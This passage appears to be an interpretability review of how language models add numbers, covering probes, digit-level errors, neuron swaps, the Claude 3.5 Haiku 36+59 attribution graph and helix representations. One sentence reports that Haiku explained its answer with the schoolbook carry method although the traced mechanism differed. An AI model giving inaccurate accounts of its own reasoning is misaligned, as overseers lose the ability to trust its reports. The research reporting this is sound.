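The same caution applies to *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that found the shared frequencies. In it, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues trained probes built from waves to read a number out of each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the average distance between that number and the correct result shrinks with depth, which they describe as the model gradually refining its answer. The average would also shrink if the model jumped straight to the right answer on each problem, but at different layers for different problems.

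They also found layers that lose the correct result, where the probe reads it from one layer but reads a wrong result from the next. In division, this happens at layer 5 in more than 10% of cases. Among the divisions the model got wrong, the probe read the correct result from at least one layer in 94.4%, compared with 56.8% for subtraction and 26.3% for multiplication. This would mean that many errors come from losing an exact answer rather than from failing to refine a rough one.

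Experiments give this some support. Štefánik and colleagues deleted suspect layers one at a time, and each of the three deletions for division removed between 27% and 64% of the errors. For multiplication, only one deletion in three helped. But a correct reading counts at any layer, so the probe has many chances to find the right number by luck. They also acknowledge that correct readings in the lower layers are very rare, so a layer can "break" a large share of them while affecting few problems. The deletions show that some layers cause errors, but not that the model had finished the division before reaching them.

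### What becomes readable first in Llama 3 8B

Using probes to test for each part of the answer separately avoids some of the trouble with averages. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta with a single token for every number from 0 to 999. The prompts have the form "Calculate: 45+23 = ", and each probe takes the vector at the last token as input. Yan divides the results into four stages, from the structure of the problem to the output.

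| Stage | What the probe or lens looks for | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the problem has the form a+b, b+a or a+a, where a is larger than b | Nearly 100% accurate by layer 14 |
| Core computation | Whether a column produces a carry | Improves from layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Core computation | Which of ten neighboring sums is correct, such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply around layer 16, nearly 100% from layer 19 |
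| Result digits | The hundreds, tens and units digits of the sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| Output | The correct sum as the logit lens's top token | First happens between layers 23 and 31 |

Taken at face value, the probe results show the reverse of a rough answer followed by an exact one. The "sum" is readable at layer 19 and its digits only later, but the design of the probes means the earlier result can't be a rough answer. All the sums from 500 to 509 have the same hundreds and tens digits, so a probe that tells them apart is reading the last digit. The probe for the hundreds digit is the closest thing to a test of rough size, and it becomes accurate later.

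The gap between layers 19 and 28 may reflect the probes rather than the model, though. The digit probes could read the units digit only after about layer 28, but the probes for neighboring sums could read it by layer 19. One likely reason is the amount of training data. The digit probes had 1,000 problems for training and testing combined, while the probes for neighboring sums had 4,000. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can easily fit 800 training examples without learning a rule that works on new problems. The last digit is also easier to pick out when the other two never change.

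The first stage contains some information about size. Distinguishing 45+23 from 23+45 requires information about which number is larger, and the probe trained to do this on two-digit numbers also works on four-digit ones. But a model could compare the sizes of the inputs without estimating their sum.

A proper test of whether the model estimates first would need a probe for rough size, such as one that sorts sums into the 400s, 500s and 600s. This probe would need as many classes and examples as the last-digit probe. Even then, the probe might be doing the addition itself, which is much easier for a rough size than for a last digit. Yan notes that all the evidence is correlational and proposes activation patching and ablation as the next step.

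Independent evidence supports at least the last stage. *All for One* (2025) also applies the logit lens to Llama 3 8B and finds that the correct answer is clearly among the top three predictions from around layer 24.

### Mistakes in single digits

If a model refined a single estimate of the sum from layer to layer, its wrong answers should be close to the right one, because the refinement would have stopped only slightly short. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave the model 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, with totals below 1,000, because it makes many mistakes on these.

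Most wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers have just one wrong digit, and often it isn't the last one. For example, 132+238+324+139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o makes the same kind of mistake when it adds 15 numbers.

A single noisy estimate could not produce this pattern. If errors follow a bell curve around the right answer, an error of 9 is always more likely than an error of 10, and 99 is more likely than 100. A wider curve makes large errors more common but never creates peaks at round numbers.

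Errors in multiples of 10 could also come from a model that combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with an exact last digit. GPT-2 XL made errors of 10, 20 or 30 in this way when Zhou and colleagues removed its long waves. But such a model should make errors of 90 more often than errors of 100. An excess of errors at exactly 100 therefore suggests that the tens digit is also stored or computed separately from the hundreds.

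Levy and Geva found a similar pattern when they asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers, differing in only one digit, is larger. The model got 6% of pairs wrong when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If it compared the numbers as two noisy quantities, it should make far fewer mistakes on pairs like 121 and 171 than on pairs like 121 and 122, and the fewest on pairs that differ in the hundreds.

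These errors are in the final answers, so they mainly show how the computation ends. A model could hold a rough estimate in its middle layers, stop using it and then build the answer from digits. Dropped carries also cause errors of exactly 10 or 100. The results are evidence against the model narrowing a single estimate until it reaches the answer, but they don't rule out that it uses an estimate earlier in the computation.

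### Swapping one digit of the answer

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the separate digits inside the network. They recorded the neurons (the individual entries of an MLP's middle step) in Llama 3 8B on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. For each neuron and each digit position, they calculated a Fisher score:

score = variation between groups of problems / variation within those groups

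Each group contains the problems with the same two digits in that position. For the units digit, 347+231 and 217+651 belong together because both involve 7+1. A neuron with a high score responds mainly to the two digits in that position. The neurons that scored above a cutoff formed three sets, one each for the units, tens and hundreds.

They then patched one set at a time in layers 15 to 24. In their example, the model is solving 347+231=578 and receives the units neurons' activations from 261+512=773. If the sets are separate, the answer should change to 573, with only the last digit taken from the other problem. Across 200 pairs of problems, the answer changed in exactly this way 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

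The hundreds digit narrows a sum to 100 neighboring values, so it counts as a rough answer. If the model computed in stages, changing the hundreds digit should also disturb the last digit. Patching the hundreds set added 45.6 percentage points to the probability of the answer with only the hundreds digit swapped. Answers that also took the other problem's units digit gained about one point in total. Parallel computation predicts this result, which comes from changing the network itself, whereas the error curves only describe readings taken from it.

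The result has limits. The original answer lost 77 points of probability, but all possible mixtures of the two answers together gained only 52. The other 25 points went to numbers that aren't mixtures of the two, and the last digit may have changed in some of those. The sets are also hardly small specialized circuits, since an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in each of these layers belong to one of them. In Llama 3 70B, the same swaps succeed less often, at 24% for the units, 15% for the tens and 33.5% for the hundreds.

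*Modular Arithmetic* also suggests that neurons that seem to represent rough size may instead represent individual digits. One neuron in layer 23 responds when the result is between 900 and 999. It could equally be detecting size or a hundreds digit of 9, and it belongs to the hundreds set. A size detector could also cover a range such as 860 to 940, which doesn't match any single digit. A researcher who finds a neuron for "about 950" therefore has to check whether its range ends where the hundreds digit changes.

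### Where an estimate could still come in

Carries make it hard to compute digits separately, because the tens digit depends on the sum of the units. To test whether the units neurons pass on a carry, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues took their activations from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, and patched them into 347+231=578, which has none. The answer should become 572 if the patch changes only the units digit, and 582 if it also brings the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so something outside the units set must handle the carry.

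That part of the network may well use an estimate. Wen and colleagues proposed that Qwen3-4B rounds a continuous carry, which they define as the value of all the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. For the tens digit of 36+59, the continuous carry is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. In their additions of three ten-digit numbers, 93% of the wrong digits in one middle column are off by one.

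The researchers also tested whether the column sums or the carries are less reliable. The model alone gets 86% of the digits right. When the researchers read the column's own sum with a probe and added the true carry, they got 96% right, compared with only 90.5% when they used the true column sum and a probe's reading of the carry. The column sums are therefore more reliable than the carries, as one would expect if the model looks up the sums but has to estimate the carries.

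If the model rounds such an estimate and uses it to work out an exact digit, that step is staged computation on a small scale, but the model is estimating the carry, not the answer. The timing does not show a rough stage either, since the column sum and the continuous carry both become readable at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

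## 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku: rough size and last digit computed side by side

Swapping single digits in Llama 3 8B suggests that models compute parts of a sum separately, but it doesn't reveal the path from the two inputs to the answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a trace of that path for one problem, 36+59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to addition and many other tasks. The researchers found one route that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. The two routes start separately from the inputs and meet near the end.

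### Building the graph

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs. It consists of features, which are artificial neurons that stay off most of the time. A feature at layer l takes the residual stream x(l) as its input and turns on only if a weighted sum passes a threshold:

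activity = w · x(l) if this exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise

An active feature adds a vector to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, which is why the transcoder is called "cross-layer". Training penalizes imitation errors and large numbers of active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

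The imitation is far from perfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers fill this gap with error terms, and they copy the attention patterns and normalization factors from Haiku's own run. With all of that fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum over the earlier features:

input to feature t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activity of the first earlier feature and w₁ is the strength of its connection to t. Each product becomes an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph. The error terms also appear in the graph, but no arrows lead into them, so the graph doesn't show where that part of the computation comes from.

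A raw graph can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the least influential nodes, typically nine out of ten, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so 36+59 is a success rather than a typical case.

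Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at texts that activate it. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so they can test a feature on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues ran "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature that responds to the size of one input appears as a stripe parallel to an axis. One that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because problems with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as a grid of isolated points.

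The researchers used these plots to correct several of their labels. From text examples alone, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually followed. The plot showed that the feature responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and not to other sums ending in 5, such as 7+8 or 1+4.

### Two routes to 95

The first route estimates the sum's approximate size. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature then feeds into a feature for a sum near 92.

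The second route handles only the last digit. A feature for an input ending in 9 feeds into one for adding something that ends in 9, which feeds into one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". This third feature promotes "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of both routes lookup table features because each one connects a particular kind of input pair to a property of the sum, like an entry in a memorized addition table.

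Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95, because 95 is three away from 92 and the next closest number ending in 5, 85, is seven away. As in GPT-2 XL, the estimate has to be off by less than 5 for this to work. The method also needs no separate carry, because an estimate of 92 for the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third route, of moderate precision, that contributes to the size estimate. Near the end, the routes feed into features for sums whose last two digits are 95, and these promote the answer. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. An 18-layer research model that Anthropic studied alongside Haiku has the same families of features, but they are less precise. It gets 98.6% of these sums right, compared with Haiku's 100%.

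When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two routes as before, so the explanation was wrong.

### Why the network needs a lookup step

A network might seem able to skip the lookup features and detect "the sum is 95" directly. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a single feature can't do this. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, plus a constant:

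p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

The functions u and v can take any form, so the feature can respond to size, to last digits or to anything else about each number. Now take two problems with the same sum, 36+59 and 37+58, and exchange their second numbers. The total input stays the same:

p(36, 59) + p(37, 58) = p(36, 58) + p(37, 59)

Both sides contain u(36), u(37), v(58), v(59) and two copies of c, so they are equal. If the feature is active on both problems on the left, both terms there exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. But 36+58 is 94 and 37+59 is 96, so a feature that is active on both 36+59 and 37+58 must also be active on at least one problem whose answer isn't 95. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

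The same argument rules out a one-step feature for "the sum ends in 5", because a feature that responds to 6+9 and 7+8 would also have to respond to 6+8 or 7+9. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is still possible, since exchanging the second numbers of 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, which also fit that description. A network can therefore compute many such digit pairs first and combine the ones that give a 5 in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found connections of this kind, with "6+9" and "7+8" both feeding into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

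A rough answer may need a lookup step as well. Without one, a feature that responds to 2+90 and 90+2 because both sums are near 92 must also respond to 2+2 or 90+90. A one-sided estimate such as "the sum is over 90" doesn't need a lookup step, because the feature can add the two sizes and compare the total with 90. A network could therefore detect that a sum is large one step before it detects the last digit, even if neither result depends on the other.

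The constraint applies to ordinary neurons and to the transcoder's features, but not to every modern network. The MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities, each computed from its own weighted sum of the inputs (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*). If one quantity is positive only when a+b exceeds 94.5 and the other only when a+b is below 95.5, their product is positive only for a sum of 95. A gated network could therefore, in principle, do this in one step, while the transcoder has to represent it as two.

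### Suppressing one route at a time

A graph describes the transcoder, and Haiku might work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues checked by intervening on Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value and recorded how the later features and the answer changed.

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| An input ends in 6 | The whole last-digit route weakens, the size route stays mostly intact, and Haiku answers 98 |
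| An input ends in 9 | The last-digit route weakens in the same way, and Haiku answers 91 |
| The inputs' rough sizes (near 30 and near 59) | The whole size route weakens, and the last-digit route does not change |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Haiku's answers spread over a range of 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Haiku's answers spread over a wider range |

The answer of 98 looks as if Haiku had added 9 to itself, got 18 and kept the 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should leave 6+6=12 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The first digit of these answers is also weak evidence that the rough size survived, because a model that recomputed the entire sum with the changed digit would get a 9 in front too, since 39+59 is 98 and 36+56 is 92. The "near 92" features are better evidence, because measurements showed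 that they stayed active.

Even so, changing the last digit without affecting the size cannot rule out staged computation. If a network estimated the size first and then used it to find the last digit, damage to the later step would leave the earlier one intact. Suppressing the rough size is more informative, because under staged computation this should also have weakened the last-digit features. They did not change, which favors parallel computation.

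The experiment could miss some ways the size estimate influences the last digit. Because a transcoder feature affects many layers at once, the researchers chose a range of layers, calculated the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance and held them fixed. A change therefore could not spread from one MLP to the next within the range, so the experiment would not detect any influence that passed through an intermediate step there. The researchers also froze the attention patterns, which removed any influence the estimate might have on which tokens later layers attend to.

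Some of the positive results are close to guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a feature almost has to affect the features it connects to directly, because the graph and the intervention use the same connection weights. The real test is whether the effects reach the answer and features two or more steps away. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the answer as the strongest confirmation. By that standard, the evidence that the last-digit route controls the last digit is stronger than the evidence that nothing passes from size to last digit.

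### Why the graph is weak evidence about order

The routes in the graph run from inputs to lookup features to properties of the sum, but this order doesn't show which layers of Haiku carry out each step. Cross-layer features merge work that the model spreads over several layers. Anthropic designed them this way because a model often strengthens the same signal over many layers, and a graph with a separate node for each repetition would be tedious to read.

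For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. A graph built with cross-layer transcoders replaces the chain with features in layer 1. In one pair of example graphs for a single analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues note that merging the chain hides a real interaction in the Copenhagen example, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other in turn.

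Merging could also turn a staged computation into a parallel one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network whose workings are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output for all 16 possible inputs with no active features in the second layer. Its features detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer directly. The transcoder's version therefore has no link between the layers, even though cutting that link in the real network destroys the answer.

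The reason lies in how training penalizes features. The longer write-up of the same study points out that a feature that is already active can write to additional layers at little extra cost. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length d to each of N layers. The penalty depends on the length of all those vectors joined together, which is

√(d² + d² + … + d²) = d√N

For four layers, this comes to 2d, while four separate features would come to 4d. Training therefore favors early features that skip the steps in between. On their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's own researchers describe a related problem in which a transcoder matches the outputs of a network that computes absolute values, but gets them by a different mechanism.

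There are suggestive signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, while in per-layer graphs they came from all depths. As noted in the study, no one knows the true circuits of these models, so the per-layer graphs could be the misleading ones.

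Shabalin and Piotrowski give another reason for suspicion. They compared transcoder features with the neurons of the original models and found that some features are nearly copies of single neurons. In two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They call the finding preliminary.

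For 36+59, these problems all bias the graph toward showing separate routes. Even if Haiku used a size estimate to compute the last digit, a cross-layer transcoder might still show two routes. The graph alone is therefore poor evidence for parallel computation, and the case for it depends mainly on the interventions. The graph is somewhat more credible because the lookup step is still visible in both routes, so the transcoder did not collapse the whole computation into a single step.

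### The same ingredients in individual neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar picture five months earlier without a transcoder. It examined single neurons in Llama 3 8B and three other models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some problems and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit it. For 226−68=158, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to even inputs or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Their combined contributions give 158 the highest logit, though no single rule determines it.

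To find the important neurons, Nikankin and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation, one neuron at a time, with its activation from another problem and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior on each of the four operations, as long as the attention heads and early MLPs in the circuit kept working. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic.

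The researchers then removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applied, and less on other problems. The model usually still answered correctly because several other heuristics supported the same answer. The mistakes it makes with all its neurons intact have a similar explanation. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but these heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

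Rules that simply add to the logits work in parallel, but the account also includes some sequential computation. Neurons that respond to only one input often pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers. This step goes from inputs to results, not from a rough result to an exact one. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own findings as a move from a bag of heuristics to a "Graph of Heuristics" because they could also trace how the early rules feed into the later ones.

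In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later searched the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the types of addition feature found in Haiku. They ran the same 10,000 sums and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They scored how well that contribution separated sums with a given last digit from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each of the ten digits, the best neuron scored at least 0.93. As a check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers unrelated to 10, such as 3 or 7, and found none.

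Neurons for the tens digit also exist, but their patterns are noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may approximate the overall sum instead of computing the tens digit. This would match Haiku, where the exact route covers only the last digit and an estimate supplies the rest. It is less clear how their suggestion fits with *Modular Arithmetic*, in which Baeumel and colleagues report separate pathways for the hundreds, tens and units digits. They found these pathways in Llama 3, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although only Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time.

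The neuron results do not depend on a transcoder, so its tendency to skip steps cannot affect them. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the transcoder features that matter most for addition in Llama 3.1 8B are mainly the near-copies of neurons. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The rough sizes and last digits in the Haiku graph are therefore unlikely to be artifacts of the method, although the arrows between them are less certain.

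### Sums in citations, word problems and code

Haiku uses the same lookup features outside ordinary addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. The feature was also active in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which a model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

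The researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" while Haiku was completing the citation, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the addition, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The lookup feature therefore affects Haiku's answer even in a text with no plus sign, which makes its effect harder to dismiss as a quirk of one prompt.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested such reuse more systematically in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as bare arithmetic, as Python code and as word problems. They found the most influential neurons for each format separately, then kept those that appeared in all three lists.

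In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with averages, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved almost all of the support for the right answer. That support fell rapidly when they removed the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed an equal number of random ones.

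Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as bare arithmetic. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the formats use one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. The experiment supports a shared output path, but it is weaker evidence for a shared calculation. By the later layers, these neurons may already carry the finished answer, and copying them would then transfer the answer without showing how the model computed it.

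The shared neurons often play different roles in different formats. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same set of heuristics in all three formats, as did 20.1% of the shared multiplication neurons. For bare addition, 387 of the shared neurons responded to a range of results and 596 to results with a particular remainder, with some neurons in both groups. These layers therefore contain both rough and exact information, consistent with the Haiku graph.

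Naganna and colleagues also trained probes to identify the exact answer at each layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. In each of the two smaller models, the layer where this happened was also the same across formats. Because the probes were trained only on exact answers, they cannot show whether a rough answer was available at an earlier layer. The study covers only problems with single-token answers and examines the MLPs only at the final token, where attention has already brought the inputs together.

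## Addition in Llama 3.1 8B: 28 neurons in one layer

In Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2024, the MLP in a single layer performs much of the computation for adding two numbers. This matters for whether a rough answer comes first, because the neurons in one MLP all receive the same input vector at once, so none can use another's output. The researchers who found this MLP built on an earlier account of how language models represent numbers.

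### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models place numbers on a helix, a curve that circles around while it moves steadily in one direction. In their formula, the vector for a number a is

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine values, which the matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, turns into a vector in the residual stream. The first value grows linearly with the number. The other eight values form four cosine and sine pairs, each of which places the number on a circle that repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The first value and the circle of period 100 contain information about the number's size.

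They tested the formula with activation patching in GPT-J, on pairs of problems that differ only in the first number. They copied the helix's approximation of the first run's vector into the second run and measured how much the logit of the first problem's answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, with alternatives for comparison.

| What replaced the vector | Rise in the logit |
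|---|---|
| The actual vector from the first run | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight part | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine values therefore capture most of the information GPT-J uses about a number. Leaving out the straight part has little effect, but size could still matter, because the circle of period 100 also separates 20 from 70.

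Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add numbers by adding angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees on the circle of period 10. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4, so the circle gives the last digit of 14. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that into logits.

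At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum works better as a replacement for the last token's vector than the 27 directions in which those vectors vary most. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in which the network adds the angles. They also fitted all four periods together, so their results don't show whether the circle that represents size forms before the others.

To test what a model could achieve with the straight part alone, they fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit), and added numbers along it. Fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 were exactly right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Across the numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to make most sums wrong. The line therefore gives only a rough answer, which the circles may make exact.

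GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with this account. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other errors to occur on problems with a carry, which is evidence against dropped carries as the cause. They suspect that GPT-J builds the helix correctly but then extracts the wrong answer from it.

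The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum fits the last token's vector much less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that its gated MLPs, which can multiply two quantities, let it use other methods.

### Finding the part of the vector to swap

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" To find where the model adds, they used distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced as an alternative to brute-force searches over groups of neurons.

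Distributed alignment search is a form of activation patching that learns which part of the vector to swap. The researcher first writes down a hypothetical algorithm with named quantities, here the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. Suppose the model is working on "two months after April", and the researcher swaps in part of its vector from "six months after October". If that part holds the starting month and nothing else, the answer should become December, two months after October. The swap extends the formula for patching a single direction to several directions at once:

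patched vector = h + R · Rᵀ(h′ − h)

where h comes from the prompt the model is working on and h′ from the other prompt. The columns of R are the directions, which are at right angles to one another. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts R until the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs on which the swap produces the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on another 512, using up to 16 of 4,096 directions. These are the best scores at the last token, on either side of the MLP in layer 18.

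| Task | First input, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just before this MLP, the two inputs to a calendar or clock question are still separate enough to swap one at a time. Just after it, swapping the starting month works about 80 percentage points less often, but the result can now be swapped. The MLP apparently adds the two inputs.

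For plain addition, the result is just as easy to swap after the MLP, but the inputs are harder to separate before it. The model may already have partly combined them by that point, which matters for whether it makes a rough estimate first.

A learned swap is trained only to produce the desired answer, so it could end up with directions that the model doesn't normally use. Testing the swap on new pairs shows that the directions generalize, but not that the model relies on them.

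Swapping entire vectors between problems avoids this problem. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) did this for three-digit addition in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Replacing the last token's vector with the one from another addition never transferred the other addition's answer up to layer 16, but always did from layer 17 on. Turning off attention in layers 18 to 32 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, so by then the last token has all the information needed, and the MLPs can finish the sum without attention. Yan counts layers from 1 and Feucht and colleagues count from 0, so Feucht and colleagues' layer 18 is Yan's layer 19, two layers after the swap begins to transfer the answer.

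### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose vectors lie mostly in the subspace that represents the result of an addition. Of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, 28 passed a cutoff that the researchers chose by eye. The same search found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28. For hours it found 26, all but one of them among the 28.

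The next table shows how often the model was right with some of this MLP's neurons set to zero. For the calendar and clock questions, the amount added is at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

| Task | All neurons intact | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
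| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The damage is unlikely to be a side effect of setting neurons to zero, because removing thousands of other neurons from the same MLP does far less harm than removing these 28. But the rest of the network was intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons do not perform addition on their own.

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the sum and saw waves. The neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The vectors that the neurons in a group add lie along the directions in which a probe finds a wave of the same period. The vectors of different groups are at right angles, so each group can set its own wave without changing the others.

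The group with period 2 has only two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. When the researchers removed just these two neurons on the months task, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbors. For example, if the answer is June, May and July become more likely.

That experiment's result looks like a rough answer, but it doesn't show that the model had one earlier. The answer is blurred because the researchers removed the part that separates neighboring numbers, which the model normally computes in the same layer as the other parts.

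### Adding 18 and 4 by remainders

For each period, the MLP only has to find the sum's remainder when divided by that period. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00", which the model treats as 18+4=22. The last column of the table gives the angle between neighboring whole numbers on each circle.

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of 22 | Angle between neighbors |
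|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 36° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 18° |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 3.6° |

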